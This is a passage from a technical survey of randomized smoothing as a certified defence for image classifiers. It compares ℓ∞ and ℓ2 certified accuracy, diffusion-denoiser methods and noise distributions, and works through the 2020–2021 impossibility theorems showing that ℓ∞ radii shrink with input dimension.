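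These results help separate the effect of dimension from the difficulty of the images. An ℓ∞ radius of 12/255 on MNIST and one of 6/255 on CIFAR-10 both require an ℓ2 radius of about 1.3. The ℓ∞ radius is half as large on CIFAR-10 because its $\sqrt d$ is larger. Dimension does not explain the drop from 62.7% to 20.3% at the same ℓ2 radius, which presumably occurs because CIFAR-10 photographs are harder to classify under noise. Even the MNIST radius of 12/255, or 0.047, is far below the usual budget of 0.3.

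The survey's leaderboard lists two ImageNet results at 1/255, 38.2% for Salman and colleagues and 28.6% for Cohen and colleagues, both from smoothing. No method had a certified accuracy above zero at the leaderboard's larger ImageNet radius. Salman and colleagues tabulate ImageNet results up to an ℓ2 radius of 3.5, which converts to 2.3/255, and they certified 17% of images at that radius. They used noise levels of up to $\sigma=1$, so the sampling limit ruled out any certificate beyond 2.5/255, however accurate the network was under noise.

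### Diffusion denoisers and results since 2022

Most of the progress in smoothing since then has come from diffusion models, which are image generators that learn to remove Gaussian noise. In 2022, Carlini's group introduced a method that puts a diffusion model in front of an ordinary classifier. For each noisy copy, the method picks the diffusion step whose noise level matches $\sigma$, runs the denoiser once to estimate the clean image, and classifies the estimate. The denoiser and classifier together count as the base classifier, so the usual certificate applies unchanged, and denoising helps by raising $p_A$.

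The gain on CIFAR-10 is modest when measured in ℓ∞. *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2023) reports that, with $\sigma=0.25$, the method from Carlini's group certified 59.8% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, and an improved version certified 61.9%. This radius converts to an ℓ∞ radius of 2.3/255. Salman and colleagues had already certified up to 63% at the same radius in 2019, with a much older kind of network and additional data.

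The 2023 experiments also included a modern image transformer trained directly on noisy images. At an ℓ2 radius of 1.5, which converts to an ℓ∞ radius of 6.9/255, it certified at most 14.6% of images at any noise level tested. Certified accuracy cannot be higher at 8/255, so this network did worse there than the adversarially trained ones. Its newer architecture did not make up for its weaker training.

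In 2026, Lin and colleagues reported a far higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, 75.2% at an ℓ2 radius of 1, which would convert to an ℓ∞ radius of 4.6/255. They also evaluated their method under ℓ∞. In their comparison, ordinary smoothing of a noise-trained network certified 21.8% at the same ℓ2 radius. But as with their other certificates, the confidence bound ignores the error in their approximation of the network. The 75.2% is therefore not evidence that smoothing can certify such a radius unless someone confirms their values of $p_A$ by sampling the real network.

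On ImageNet, a stronger classifier helps even without a denoiser. In *DiffSmooth* (2023), the large transformer BEiT certified 36.0% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.5 with $\sigma=0.5$, compared with 24.6% for the older ResNet-50 network. Certifying an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255 requires a slightly larger ℓ2 radius. At an ℓ2 radius of 2, neither network certified any images, because sampling can certify a radius of at most 1.9 at this noise level.

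Recent work on denoisers mainly reports ℓ2 results, so ℓ∞ figures must be converted from them. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) trains a single network to both denoise and classify. The network beats the method from Carlini's group on ImageNet by 5.3% on average and by up to 11.6% at larger radii, using about one eighty-fifth of the compute on average. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) makes each denoising step depend on the results of earlier steps, and also improves ℓ2 certified accuracy on ImageNet.

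Denoisers have more trouble as the noise grows. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, write the denoised image as

$$\hat x=x+\sigma\,(z-\hat z),$$

where $z$ is the true noise, scaled to a standard deviation of 1, and $\hat z$ is the denoiser's estimate of it. The formula multiplies any error in the estimate by $\sigma$. When they denoised 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the results moved further from the originals as $\sigma$ increased, both in ℓ2 distance and in a measure of visual similarity. Their remedy is to search for noise that the denoiser handles badly and train the classifier on the resulting images. This raised certified accuracy under ℓ2 on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, although the denoiser still makes the same errors.

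The noise levels in use are well below what certification at 8/255 requires on ImageNet. The main ImageNet experiments in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) use a denoiser with 552 million parameters, a classifier with 305 million, and 10,000 noisy copies of each image, with $\sigma$ set to 0.5 or 1 depending on the image. The sampling limit is then $3.2\sigma$, so the largest possible ℓ∞ radius, at $\sigma=1$, is 2.1/255. Certified accuracy at 8/255 would be zero even if the classifier were right on every noisy copy. Certifying any image at 8/255 with 10,000 copies would require $\sigma$ to be at least 3.8.

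## Would a different kind of noise certify more?

All the radii so far came from Gaussian noise, which suits an ℓ2 attacker. For ℓ∞, several groups published proofs in 2020 and 2021 that the factor of $\sqrt d$ remains for very wide classes of noise. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues had suspected that other distributions would give similarly natural guarantees for other norms, and they were right about ℓ1.

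### Noise that suits an ℓ1 attacker

Suppose the user adds to each number an independent random value between $-h$ and $h$, with all values equally likely. The noisy copies then fill a cube of side $2h$ around the input. An attacker with an ℓ1 budget of $r$ can move one number by $r$, which shifts the cube sideways and uncovers a slab with a share $r/(2h)$ of its volume. Spreading the budget over several numbers uncovers no more than that. At worst the base classifier returned $A$ everywhere in the slab and never returns it in the new territory, so $A$ keeps its majority for every ℓ1 change smaller than

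$$R_1=2h\left(p_A-\tfrac12\right).$$

The input dimension does not appear in this formula. In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) compared networks trained with this uniform noise to networks trained with Laplace noise, the earlier choice for ℓ1. The density of Laplace noise falls off exponentially on both sides of zero. The table gives certified accuracy at four ℓ1 radii.

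| Dataset and noise | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Laplace | 61% | 39% | 16% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, uniform | 70% | 59% | 43% | 18% |
| ImageNet, Laplace | 48% | 40% | 26% | 14% |
| ImageNet, uniform | 55% | 49% | 42% | 25% |

Changing the noise more than doubled certified accuracy at some radii. An ImageNet input has 49 times as many numbers as a CIFAR-10 input, but the certified ℓ1 radii are about the same for both datasets.

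At the same standard deviation $\sigma$, uniform noise certifies a larger ℓ1 radius than Laplace noise when $p_A$ is below about 0.94, and a smaller one when $p_A$ is above that. When $p_A=0.75$, the radius is $0.87\sigma$ with uniform noise and $0.49\sigma$ with Laplace noise. When $p_A=0.99$, it is $1.70\sigma$ with uniform noise and $2.77\sigma$ with Laplace noise.

### Why an ℓ∞ guarantee requires large noise

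In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) calculated how large the noise must be to protect every possible base classifier. They measure confidence by the score gap, the difference between the two highest class probabilities. For a given ℓ∞ budget $\epsilon$ and gap $\tau$, the noise protects a base classifier if no change within the budget alters the smoothed label at any input whose gap exceeds $\tau$.

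This requirement limits how much the noise may differ from a shifted copy of itself. Suppose that, for some allowed attack, a region of input space holds 80% of the noisy copies before the attack and 20% after it. A classifier can return $A$ with probability 0.9 inside the region and 0.4 outside. Before the attack, the overall probability of $A$ is $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.4=0.8$, so the score gap is 0.6. After the attack, it is $0.2\times0.9+0.8\times0.4=0.5$, a tie. This noise therefore fails the requirement for every $\tau$ below 0.6, the difference between 80% and 20%. The largest such difference over all regions is the total variation distance. In general, noise that meets the requirement is within total variation distance $\tau$ of each of its allowed shifts.

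Now consider an input that consists of a single number, which the attacker can shift by $s$. Cut the line into intervals of length $s$, so that the shift carries each interval onto the next. If the probability of the intervals rose by more than $\tau$ on the way from the far tail to some interval, the noise and its shifted copy would differ by more than $\tau$. Intervals far out in the tail have almost no probability, so no interval of length $s$ can hold more than a share $\tau$ of the noise. With $\tau=0.1$, for example, the five intervals between $-2.5s$ and $2.5s$ hold at most half of the noise, and the rest must lie further out. Blum and colleagues use a separate argument for large $\tau$: if nearly all the noise were within $s/2$ of zero, almost none of the shifted copy would be. Together the two arguments give, for noise $\eta$,

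$$\mathbb E[\eta^2]\ \ge\ \frac{s^2}{200}\cdot\frac{1-\tau}{\tau^2}.$$

An attacker who changes each of the $d$ input numbers by $\epsilon$ shifts the noise by a Euclidean distance of $\epsilon\sqrt d$ towards a corner of the ℓ∞ cube. Along that direction the problem is one-dimensional again, with shift $s=\epsilon\sqrt d$, so the noise must have a large component in the direction of each corner.

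If several directions are perpendicular, Pythagoras' theorem lets us add up the squared components of the noise along them. In two dimensions, $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ are perpendicular corners. To double the dimension, write each vector twice in a row, once with the same signs and once with the signs of the second half reversed. This gives $d$ perpendicular corners when $d$ is a power of two, and more than $d/2$ otherwise. Adding up the components gives the theorem for ℓ∞:

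$$\mathbb E\,\|\eta\|_2^2\ \ge\ \frac{\epsilon^2d^2}{800}\cdot\frac{1-\tau}{\tau^2}.$$

Dividing by $d$ gives the average squared noise per number, which still grows in proportion to $d$. The typical noise on a number therefore grows as $\sqrt d$, as it does with Gaussian noise.

This bound on the average would allow nearly all the noise to be on a few numbers, with the rest of the image left clean. To rule that out, Blum and colleagues remove the noisiest number. The attacker can leave that number unchanged, so the noise on the other $d-1$ numbers must meet the same requirement, and the theorem applies to them with $d-1$ in place of $d$. Repeating this until 1% of the numbers remain shows that at least 99% of the original $d$ numbers have noise with a mean square of at least one hundredth of the average bound.

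### How much the constants matter

For an ImageNet-sized input, a budget of 8/255 and a gap of 0.5, the theorem requires a root-mean-square noise of about 0.6, but it guarantees noise of only 0.06 for 99% of the individual numbers in the input. Gaussian smoothing needs a $\sigma$ of about 18, because a gap of 0.5 can mean $p_A=0.75$ and $p_B=0.25$, which certifies an ℓ2 radius of only $0.67\sigma$, and the budget requires a radius of 12.2. The theorem settles how the noise grows with $d$, but the noise known to work is still about 30 times what the theorem requires.

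Blum and colleagues write that they did not try to optimise the constants, and two changes close most of the gap. First, averaging over all $2^d$ corners, instead of adding up a perpendicular set, removes the loss when $d$ is not a power of two. Second, for a gap of 0.5, the smallest standard deviation that satisfies the one-dimensional condition is $s/2$, achieved by a coin toss between $-s/2$ and $s/2$, while the general formula gives only $s/10$. With both changes, the required noise is $\epsilon\sqrt d/2$, or 6.1 in the ImageNet example. For a gap of 0.5, any noise the user adds to the input therefore needs at least about a third of the standard deviation that Gaussian noise needs.

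The published bound is much weaker for confident predictions. At $p_A=0.99$, the gap is 0.98 and the bound falls to 0.06, while Gaussian smoothing needs 5.2. Practical certificates mostly rely on a high $p_A$, so the theorem only weakly limits how much a better noise could gain them.

Blum and colleagues also conclude that noise drawn independently for each number must be heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a Gaussian. But this condition would exclude a Gaussian only if the same $\sigma$ had to serve in every dimension. They show in their appendix that, in any given dimension, Gaussian noise with a large enough $\sigma$ meets the requirement.

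One experiment enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 48 and 64 and raised $\sigma$ in proportion, from 0.12 to 0.18 and 0.24. Certified accuracy at each ℓ∞ radius stayed about the same. This agrees with a radius proportional to $\sigma/\sqrt d$, but the experiment tested only Gaussian noise, for which the formula already implies that relation. Doubling the noise presumably did little harm because enlarging an image adds pixels without adding detail, so a network can average the extra noise away.

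Yang and colleagues object that a proof about the size of the noise is only indirect evidence, because it does not show that large noise makes the classifier useless. Their impossibility theorem, covered in the next section, limits the radius itself.

### Independent noise on every number

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, bound the radius directly for a large class of symmetric noise that the user draws independently, from the same distribution, for each number. Their result covers all the ℓp norms with $p>2$. (The ℓp norm raises the size of each change to the power $p$, adds up the results and takes the $p$-th root, so the largest changes count for more as $p$ grows.) The largest radius that anyone can certify shrinks as

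$$O\!\left(\frac{1}{d^{\,1/2-1/p}}\right).$$

For ℓ∞ this is $1/\sqrt d$. For ℓ4, an intermediate case, it is $1/d^{1/4}$, a factor of about 20 on ImageNet instead of 388.

The central limit theorem explains why the shape of independent noise matters so little. Consider an opponent whose classifier adds up all the noisy numbers and returns $A$ if the total is below a threshold. The noise in the total is a sum of $d$ independent values, so it is nearly Gaussian, with standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt d$, whatever the distribution of each value. An attacker who raises every number by $\epsilon$ raises the total by $\epsilon d$. The label can therefore change once $\epsilon$ exceeds

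$$\frac{\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)}{\sqrt d}.$$

This is exactly the ℓ∞ radius that Gaussian noise certifies. So in high dimension, no independent noise drawn from a fixed distribution with finite variance can certify a noticeably larger ℓ∞ radius than Gaussian noise with the same $\sigma$ and $p_A$.

Other noise can certify less, because the opponent may have a better test than the total. Against Laplace noise, counting how many numbers lie above their original values is a better test, and it reduces the ℓ∞ radius to 0.71 times the Gaussian one. Cauchy noise has infinite variance and values so extreme that the total is useless as a test, but counting still works, so the radius still shrinks as $1/\sqrt d$.

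Uniform noise performs best under ℓ1 but is far worse than Gaussian noise under ℓ∞. Uniform noise is drawn from a cube with sides of length $2h$, centered on the input. When every coordinate of the input shifts by $\epsilon$, the old and new cubes share a fraction $(1-\epsilon/2h)^d$ of their volume, which falls quickly as $d$ grows. To certify 8/255 on ImageNet at $p_A=0.75$, uniform noise would need a standard deviation of about 4,700, compared with 18 for Gaussian noise.

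Kumar and colleagues prove that the ℓp radius shrinks as $O(1/d^{1-1/p})$ for this noise, which is $1/d$ for ℓ∞. They also prove a rate of $O(1/d)$ for noise drawn uniformly from an ℓ1 ball, but part of that poor rate is due to weaker noise, because the typical noise on each coordinate shrinks as $1/d$ when the ball's size is fixed.

All these comparisons hold $p_A$ fixed, so a different noise could still help if networks classified images more accurately under it. Kumar and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and found that the top-class probability depended on the noise's variance, not its shape.

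### Noise that is symmetric but not independent

A user could also draw the noise for all the numbers jointly, for example by picking a random direction and then a random length. Wu, Bojchevski and colleagues (2021), in *Completing the Picture*, extend the limit to all noise of this kind, whose density depends only on the distance from the input. Let $\rho$ be the radius of a ball around the input that contains a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies. (The exact formula divides $p_A$ by $1-5\times10^{-7}$ first.) Then the certified ℓ∞ radius is below

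$$\frac{5\rho}{d}.$$

For Gaussian noise, $\rho$ is very close to $\sigma\sqrt d$, so the bound is about $5\sigma/\sqrt d$. The true Gaussian radius is $2.3\sigma/\sqrt d$ at $p_A=0.99$ and reaches $4.9\sigma/\sqrt d$ at the largest $p_A$ the bound covers. The bound is nearly exact for extremely confident predictions, but about twice the true radius at $p_A=0.99$.

Wu and colleagues also prove a bound of $5\rho/\sqrt d$ on the ℓ2 radius for any continuous noise that is symmetric about the origin. They describe this as a curse of dimensionality for ℓ2. The bound is consistent with the earlier finding that the Gaussian ℓ2 radius does not depend on $d$, because it shrinks as $1/\sqrt d$ only if the total length of the noise stays fixed. If the noise on each number keeps the same $\sigma$, the total length grows as $\sqrt d$ and the bound stays constant. They evaluated one of their ℓ2 bounds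 on 100 CIFAR-10 images and report that the certified radii come close to it.

### The best shape for each attacker

Yang and colleagues derive the best noise for a given attacker. If noise is spread evenly over a shape with a volume of 1 and the shape is shifted slightly, the volume that sticks out of the original position is the probability that an opponent can turn against $A$. This volume equals the length of the shift times the area of the shadow that the shape casts in that direction. The best shape minimizes this volume for the worst shift the attacker may choose.

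In high dimension, for example, an ℓ1 attacker with a small budget $r$ can expose a volume of $r$ with a cube and about $1.65r$ with a ball, so the cube is better against ℓ1 attacks. An ℓ∞ attacker with a small budget $\epsilon$ can expose $d\epsilon$ with the cube and about $1.65\,\epsilon\sqrt d$ with the ball. On ImageNet these volumes are $150{,}528\,\epsilon$ and about $640\,\epsilon$, so the cube is about 235 times worse against ℓ∞ attacks.

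Yang and colleagues prove that the best shape is a Wulff crystal, named after the physicist George Wulff, who in 1901 described the shape that minimises a crystal's surface energy for a given volume. The crystal for a given attacker is built from line segments drawn through the origin towards each corner of the set of allowed attacks. It contains every point that is a sum of one point from each segment. The crystal is a cube for ℓ1, where the segments lie along the axes, and a ball for ℓ2.

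For ℓ∞, the crystal is a rhombus in two dimensions and a rhombic dodecahedron in three. In higher dimensions it is a complicated polytope that is hard to sample from. But a ball approximates it to within a constant factor, and the volume the ball exposes approaches the minimum as $d$ grows. So for large images, the ideal ℓ∞ noise would be hardly better than noise with spherical contours, such as Gaussian noise.

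The theorem applies to uniform noise and to other distributions whose contours enclose equal volumes, but only for inputs where $p_A$ is barely above one half. When the classifier is confident, another noise shape can certify a larger radius, as the ℓ1 figures for $p_A=0.99$ show.

Yang and colleagues tested many noise distributions. For each one, they trained networks at a range of noise sizes and took the best result at every radius. On CIFAR-10, noise with spherical contours gave higher certified accuracy under ℓ∞ than noise with cubical contours or contours shaped like the ℓ1 ball. Under ℓ2, the other spherical distributions performed about as well as the Gaussian but did not beat it.

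### Is Gaussian noise a poor choice in high dimension?

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing*, argue that a different kind of noise would certify more, even for ℓ2. On CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise with $\sigma=0.25$ has a typical ℓ2 length of 13.9, and 95% of samples fall within about 0.35 of that, so nearly all the noisy copies lie in a thin shell far from the original image. Zhang and colleagues reason that noise closer to the original image would make the base classifier more accurate.

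They express the trade-off as an optimisation problem. Let $\pi_0$ be the density of the noise and $\pi_\delta$ the density after an attack $\delta$. The lowest probability of $A$ that an attacker can cause is

$$\max_{\lambda\ge0}\left[\lambda\,p_A-\max_{\delta}\int\big(\lambda\,\pi_0(z)-\pi_\delta(z)\big)_+\,dz\right],$$

where the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. The first term is larger when the classifier is accurate under noise. The second is smaller when the noise overlaps well with its shifted copies. For Gaussian noise and ℓ2 attacks, the result agrees with the Neyman-Pearson certificate. The benefit of this form is that it also handles noise for which nobody has a simple formula, because the user can estimate the integral by sampling.

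Zhang and colleagues then propose a new density for ℓ2,

$$\pi_0(z)\ \propto\ \|z\|_2^{-k}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|z\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Lowering $\sigma$ and raising $k$ both shorten the noise, but lowering $\sigma$ also makes the shell thinner, while raising $k$ leaves its thickness almost unchanged. On networks that other groups had trained with Gaussian noise, raising $k$ increased certified accuracy by one to three percentage points, for example from 43% to 46% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, and from 37% to 39% on ImageNet at a radius of 1.

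There are good reasons to doubt that the new shape caused this gain. Yang and colleagues trained new networks for each noise and found that spherical distributions, including this family, were no better than the Gaussian. In high dimension, the component of spherical noise along any one direction is nearly Gaussian, with a standard deviation equal to the noise's typical length divided by $\sqrt d$. So unless $k$ is close to $d$, raising $k$ has almost the same effect as lowering $\sigma$. The extra parameter may have helped only by allowing noise sizes between the few used in training.

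A later result supports this reading. Shu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing*, replaced the exponent 2 in the Gaussian density with other values. They proved that the formula for the certified radius approaches the Gaussian one as $d$ grows, and every exponent gave almost the same certified accuracy in their experiments. They also report gains from noise that combines other exponents with a factor like $\|z\|_2^{-k}$, but those gains come from certificates that sample under a second distribution.

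For ℓ∞, Zhang and colleagues replace $\|z\|_2^{-k}$ with $\|z\|_\infty^{-k}$ in the noise density, which gives a mixed-norm noise. Among points at the same Euclidean distance, those towards the cube's corners have the smallest ℓ∞ norm, so this noise is densest in the directions where an ℓ∞ attacker can move furthest. The table compares it with Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10.

| ℓ∞ radius | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 | 10/255 | 12/255 |
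|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 58% | 42% | 31% | 25% | 18% | 13% |
| Mixed-norm | 60% | 47% | 38% | 32% | 23% | 17% |

The best evidence in favour of another noise for ℓ∞ comes from mixed-norm noise, which certifies about as many images at 8/255 as Gaussian noise does at 6/255, a radius one third larger. The theorems of Kumar and of Wu do not rule out such a gain, because mixed-norm noise is neither independent across coordinates nor spherical. The theorem of Blum's group covers this noise, but its constants are too loose to rule out a gain of this size.

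However, symmetry limits what mixed-norm noise can certify, because reversing the sign of the noise on any one number leaves the density unchanged. Along the direction of a corner, the noise is therefore a sum of many terms with independent random signs, which is again nearly Gaussian, with a standard deviation equal to the root-mean-square noise per number. The opponent who adds up all the numbers can change the label at about the same $\epsilon$ as with Gaussian noise of the same size and $p_A$, again unless $k$ is close to $d$.

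So the improvement on CIFAR-10 must come from a higher $p_A$ or from a better choice of noise size. Kumar and colleagues did not test this noise, but they found that the noise's shape had no real effect on $p_A$, so noise size is the more likely source. Certifying the same networks with Gaussian noise at many more values of $\sigma$ would settle the question.

The other evidence from Zhang and colleagues does not carry over to large images. In a five-dimensional toy problem, mixed-norm noise gave a better trade-off between accuracy and robustness than spherical noise. But with so few dimensions, the sums are not close to Gaussian, and the Wulff crystal is still quite different from a ball. In the same problem, noise that uses the ℓ∞ norm in both factors did worse than spherical noise, so the attacker's norm is a poor guide to choosing the noise. On ImageNet, their method produced no non-trivial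 ℓ∞ certificates.

Later comparisons mostly favour the Gaussian. *Privacy-preserving Universal Adversarial Defense for Black-box Models* (2024) compares Gaussian, Laplace, Pareto and Cauchy noise of equal scale, and finds that the Gaussian generally certifies the largest radius under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ for most values of $p_A$. It also trains a separate network for each of many noise exponents and concludes that neither 1 (Laplace) nor 2 (Gaussian) is exactly optimal. However, that experiment used only 1,000 samples to compute the radii, and small gains could come from differences between the separately trained networks.

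*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) tests noise whose size varies from pixel to pixel. Gaussian noise again gives the best trade-off between certified accuracy and radius under ℓ∞.

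## Can any smoothing scheme escape the bound?

The theorems of Blum, Kumar and Wu all assume that the user adds noise from the same distribution to every input. A user could instead choose different noise for each image, or replace the image with a randomly distorted version that is not a sum of image and noise. Yang and colleagues prove a limit that covers all of these schemes.

A limit this general needs a condition on accuracy, because wide enough noise makes noisy copies of any two images look alike. The smoothed classifier then returns the same label everywhere, and its certified radius can be arbitrarily large. The theorem therefore limits the radius only for noise that preserves some information about the input.

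### What counts as useful smoothing

A smoothing scheme assigns each input $x$ a probability distribution $q_x$, from which the user draws the copies to classify. In Gaussian smoothing, $q_x$ is a Gaussian centred on $x$. Yang and colleagues consider base classifiers with two labels, so the set $U$ of points labelled $A$ determines the classifier. The probability of $A$ at $x$ is $q_x(U)$.

They call a scheme useful, with radius $\epsilon$, margin $s$ and distinguishability $a$, if it meets two conditions:

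1. **Robustness.** If $\|x-y\|<\epsilon$, then every region $U$ with $q_x(U)\ge\tfrac12+s$ also has $q_y(U)\ge\tfrac12$.
2. **Accuracy.** If $\|x-y\|\ge1$, then some region $U$ has $|q_x(U)-q_y(U)|\ge a$.

If the robustness condition holds, a top-class probability of $\tfrac12+s$ is enough to certify a radius of $\epsilon$. The condition must hold for every region $U$, as with any Neyman-Pearson certificate.

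The accuracy condition requires that some classifier can partly tell apart the noisy copies of two distant inputs. The classifier can differ for each pair, and nobody needs to know how to train it. Yang and colleagues call this a very mild assumption. With pixel values from 0 to 1, two images are at ℓ∞ distance 1 if at least one value is 0 in one image and 1 in the other.

Gaussian noise with $\sigma=0.74$ meets the accuracy condition with $a=0.5$. The hardest pairs of inputs to distinguish differ in only one coordinate, and the total variation distance between their noisy copies is 0.5. At $p_A=0.75$ (so $s=0.25$), this noise certifies an ℓ∞ radius of $0.5/\sqrt d$, which is 2.3/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.33/255 on ImageNet.

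### Smoothing as a map from inputs to distributions

Yang and colleagues treat a scheme as a map from each input $x$ to the distribution $q_x$. They measure distances between inputs with the attacker's norm and distances between distributions with total variation.

Under the accuracy condition, inputs at least 1 apart have distributions at least $a$ apart. The robustness condition implies that inputs closer than $\epsilon$ have distributions at most $2s$ apart. For two such inputs $x$ and $y$, let $G(p)$ be the highest probability that $q_x$ gives to any region with probability $p$ under $q_y$. The best region includes the points with the highest density ratio first, so $G$ is concave. The total variation distance is the largest gap between $G(p)$ and $p$, and concavity makes the gap at $p=\tfrac12$ at least half of that. Robustness limits the gap at $\tfrac12$ to $s$, so the largest gap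 is at most $2s$.

This gives a crude limit on $\epsilon$. A path from $x$ to an input at distance 1 takes about $1/\epsilon$ steps, and each step changes the distribution by at most $2s$. The total change must be at least $a$, so $\epsilon$ cannot be much larger than $2s/a$. This limit does not depend on the dimension because the argument uses only one direction, and the factor of $\sqrt d$ comes from considering many directions at once.

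A map with distortion $D$ stretches some distances up to $D$ times as much as others. A smoothing scheme with a large $\epsilon$ would give a map of low distortion from the space of inputs to the space of distributions, but no such map exists for ℓ∞ in high dimension.

### The cotype of a norm

The proof compares the two spaces by adding up vectors with random signs. Take any vectors $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and let each sign $\sigma_j$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. A norm has cotype 2 with constant $C$ if, for every choice of vectors,

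$$\mathbb E\,\Big\|\sum_{j}\sigma_jx_j\Big\|\ \ge\ \frac1C\Big(\sum_j\|x_j\|^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

The smallest such $C$ is the cotype-2 constant, $C_2$. When length is Euclidean and the vectors are perpendicular, the two sides are equal with $C=1$ by Pythagoras' theorem. Vectors that are not perpendicular need a slightly larger constant, which does not depend on the dimension.

For ℓ∞, take the $d$ unit vectors, each of which changes only one coordinate, by 1. Their signed sum is $(\pm1,\pm1,\dots,\pm1)$, which has an ℓ∞ length of 1 whatever the signs. The square root on the right-hand side is $\sqrt d$, so the inequality becomes $1\ge\sqrt d/C$, and $C_2$ is at least $\sqrt d$.

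The same vectors work for the other ℓp norms. The signed sum has an ℓp length of $d^{1/p}$, so

$$C_2\ \ge\ d^{\,1/2-1/p}.$$

This is the same power of $d$ as in the limit from Kumar's group. For ℓ1 and ℓ2 the exponent is zero or negative, so these vectors give no bound that grows with $d$. No norm is much worse than ℓ∞, because a theorem of Fritz John implies that $C_2$ grows no faster than $\sqrt d$.

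Distributions under total variation distance behave more like Euclidean vectors. By Khintchine's inequality, a sum of real numbers with random signs has an average absolute value of at least $1/\sqrt2$ times the square root of the sum of their squares. Applying this to the densities at every point and integrating gives a cotype-2 constant of at most $\sqrt2$ in any dimension.

### From cotype to a limit on the radius

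The argument is short if the map from inputs to distributions is linear. By the accuracy condition, each unit vector changes the distribution by at least $a$. The cotype inequality for distributions then implies that a random signed sum of these changes has an average size of at least $a\sqrt{d/2}$. But that sum is the effect of moving the input to a corner of the ℓ∞ cube, at distance 1. By the robustness condition and linearity, such a move changes the distribution by at most $2s/\epsilon$. Combining the two gives

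$$\epsilon\ \le\ \frac{2\sqrt2\,s}{a\sqrt d}.$$

No real scheme is linear over the whole input space, because total variation distance cannot exceed 1 however far the input moves. To handle this, Yang and colleagues use results from *Sketching and Embedding are Equivalent for Norms* (Andoni, Krauthgamer and Razenshteyn, 2014), which studies sketches, short random summaries of points used to estimate whether two points are close or far apart. For ℓp norms, earlier researchers had found sketches whose size does not depend on the dimension when $p\le2$ and had proved that none exist when $p>2$, and the same threshold applies to smoothing.

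Andoni and colleagues work with threshold maps, which keep close points close and distant points apart but guarantee little about the distances in between. A useful smoothing scheme is a threshold map. The proof converts it into a linear map in three steps:

1. Replace the total variation distance with its square root. The distributions then behave like points in a Hilbert space, a Euclidean space that may have infinitely many dimensions.
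2. Build a new map into a Hilbert space that controls distances at every scale. This step requires $s/a\le1/162$.
3. Convert that map into a linear map with distortion proportional to $(s/a)^{1/4}/\epsilon$.

The linear map leads into a space that measures length with the ℓp formula for $p=0.99$. Andoni and colleagues explain that replacing 0.99 with 1 in general, without extra distortion that grows with the dimension, would require solving a problem that Kwapień posed in 1969. Yang and colleagues do not need to solve it, because the cotype inequality also holds for $p=0.99$. The argument for linear maps then shows that the distortion must be at least proportional to the cotype constant of the attacker's norm. This gives their theorem. There are universal constants $c$ and $K$ such that every useful scheme with $s/a<c$ has

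$$\epsilon\ \le\ K\left(\frac sa\right)^{1/4}\frac1{C_2}.$$

For the ℓp norms, $\epsilon$ is therefore at most of order $\min(1,\,d^{1/p-1/2})$, which is $1/\sqrt d$ for ℓ∞. For ℓ1 and ℓ2 the bound is a constant, so no scheme covered by the theorem can certify a radius that grows with the dimension.

Choosing the noise separately for each input cannot improve this rate. The simplest case is when the user varies only the size of Gaussian noise. On an ImageNet-sized input, nearly every noise vector has a length within about $2\sigma$ of $388\sigma$. Raising $\sigma$ by 1% increases the typical length by about $3.9\sigma$, so an opponent can distinguish the two noise levels almost perfectly by measuring a noisy copy's distance from the input. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) calculates this effect exactly and concludes that certifying a reasonable distance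 requires similar values of $\sigma$ at the original and perturbed inputs.

Ordinary Gaussian noise achieves the theorem's dependence on $d$, though not its dependence on $s/a$. When $\sigma$ is as high as the accuracy condition allows, the certified ℓ∞ radius is about $(s/a)/\sqrt d$ for small $s$ and $a$.

### How the three results from 2020 compare

Yang and colleagues learned of the results from Blum's and Kumar's groups only after submitting their own. The table compares the three groups' theorems for ℓ∞.

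| Group | Noise covered | What the theorem limits | Accuracy condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blum and colleagues | Any one distribution added to every input | Size of the noise | None |
| Kumar and colleagues | A class of symmetric noise, independent for each number | Certified radius | None |
| Yang and colleagues | Any distribution for each input | Certified radius | Inputs at distance 1 stay distinguishable |

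Yang and colleagues describe the theorem by Blum's group as indirect and the one by Kumar's group as less general than their own. The first criticism is fair, because noise with a large variance does not always destroy information. Suppose the user adds a random multiple of 10 to every pixel value. The variance can be very large, but the original values lie between 0 and 1, so a base classifier can recover the image exactly. This noise would not certify anything by itself, but it shows why a bound on variance does not directly limit accuracy.

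The proofs by Blum's group and by Yang and colleagues both start from a limit on the total variation distance between the noise before and after an attack. For two labels the limit is the same, because a margin of $s$ is a score gap of $2s$. From this limit, Blum's group derives a minimum size for the noise, with explicit constants, while Yang and colleagues derive a maximum radius.

Blum and colleagues write that dividing a Gaussian ℓ2 radius by $\sqrt d$ is an almost optimal way to certify ℓ∞ robustness by smoothing. Yang and colleagues likewise conclude that Gaussian noise has the optimal dependence on dimension.

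### Confident predictions and the size of the constants

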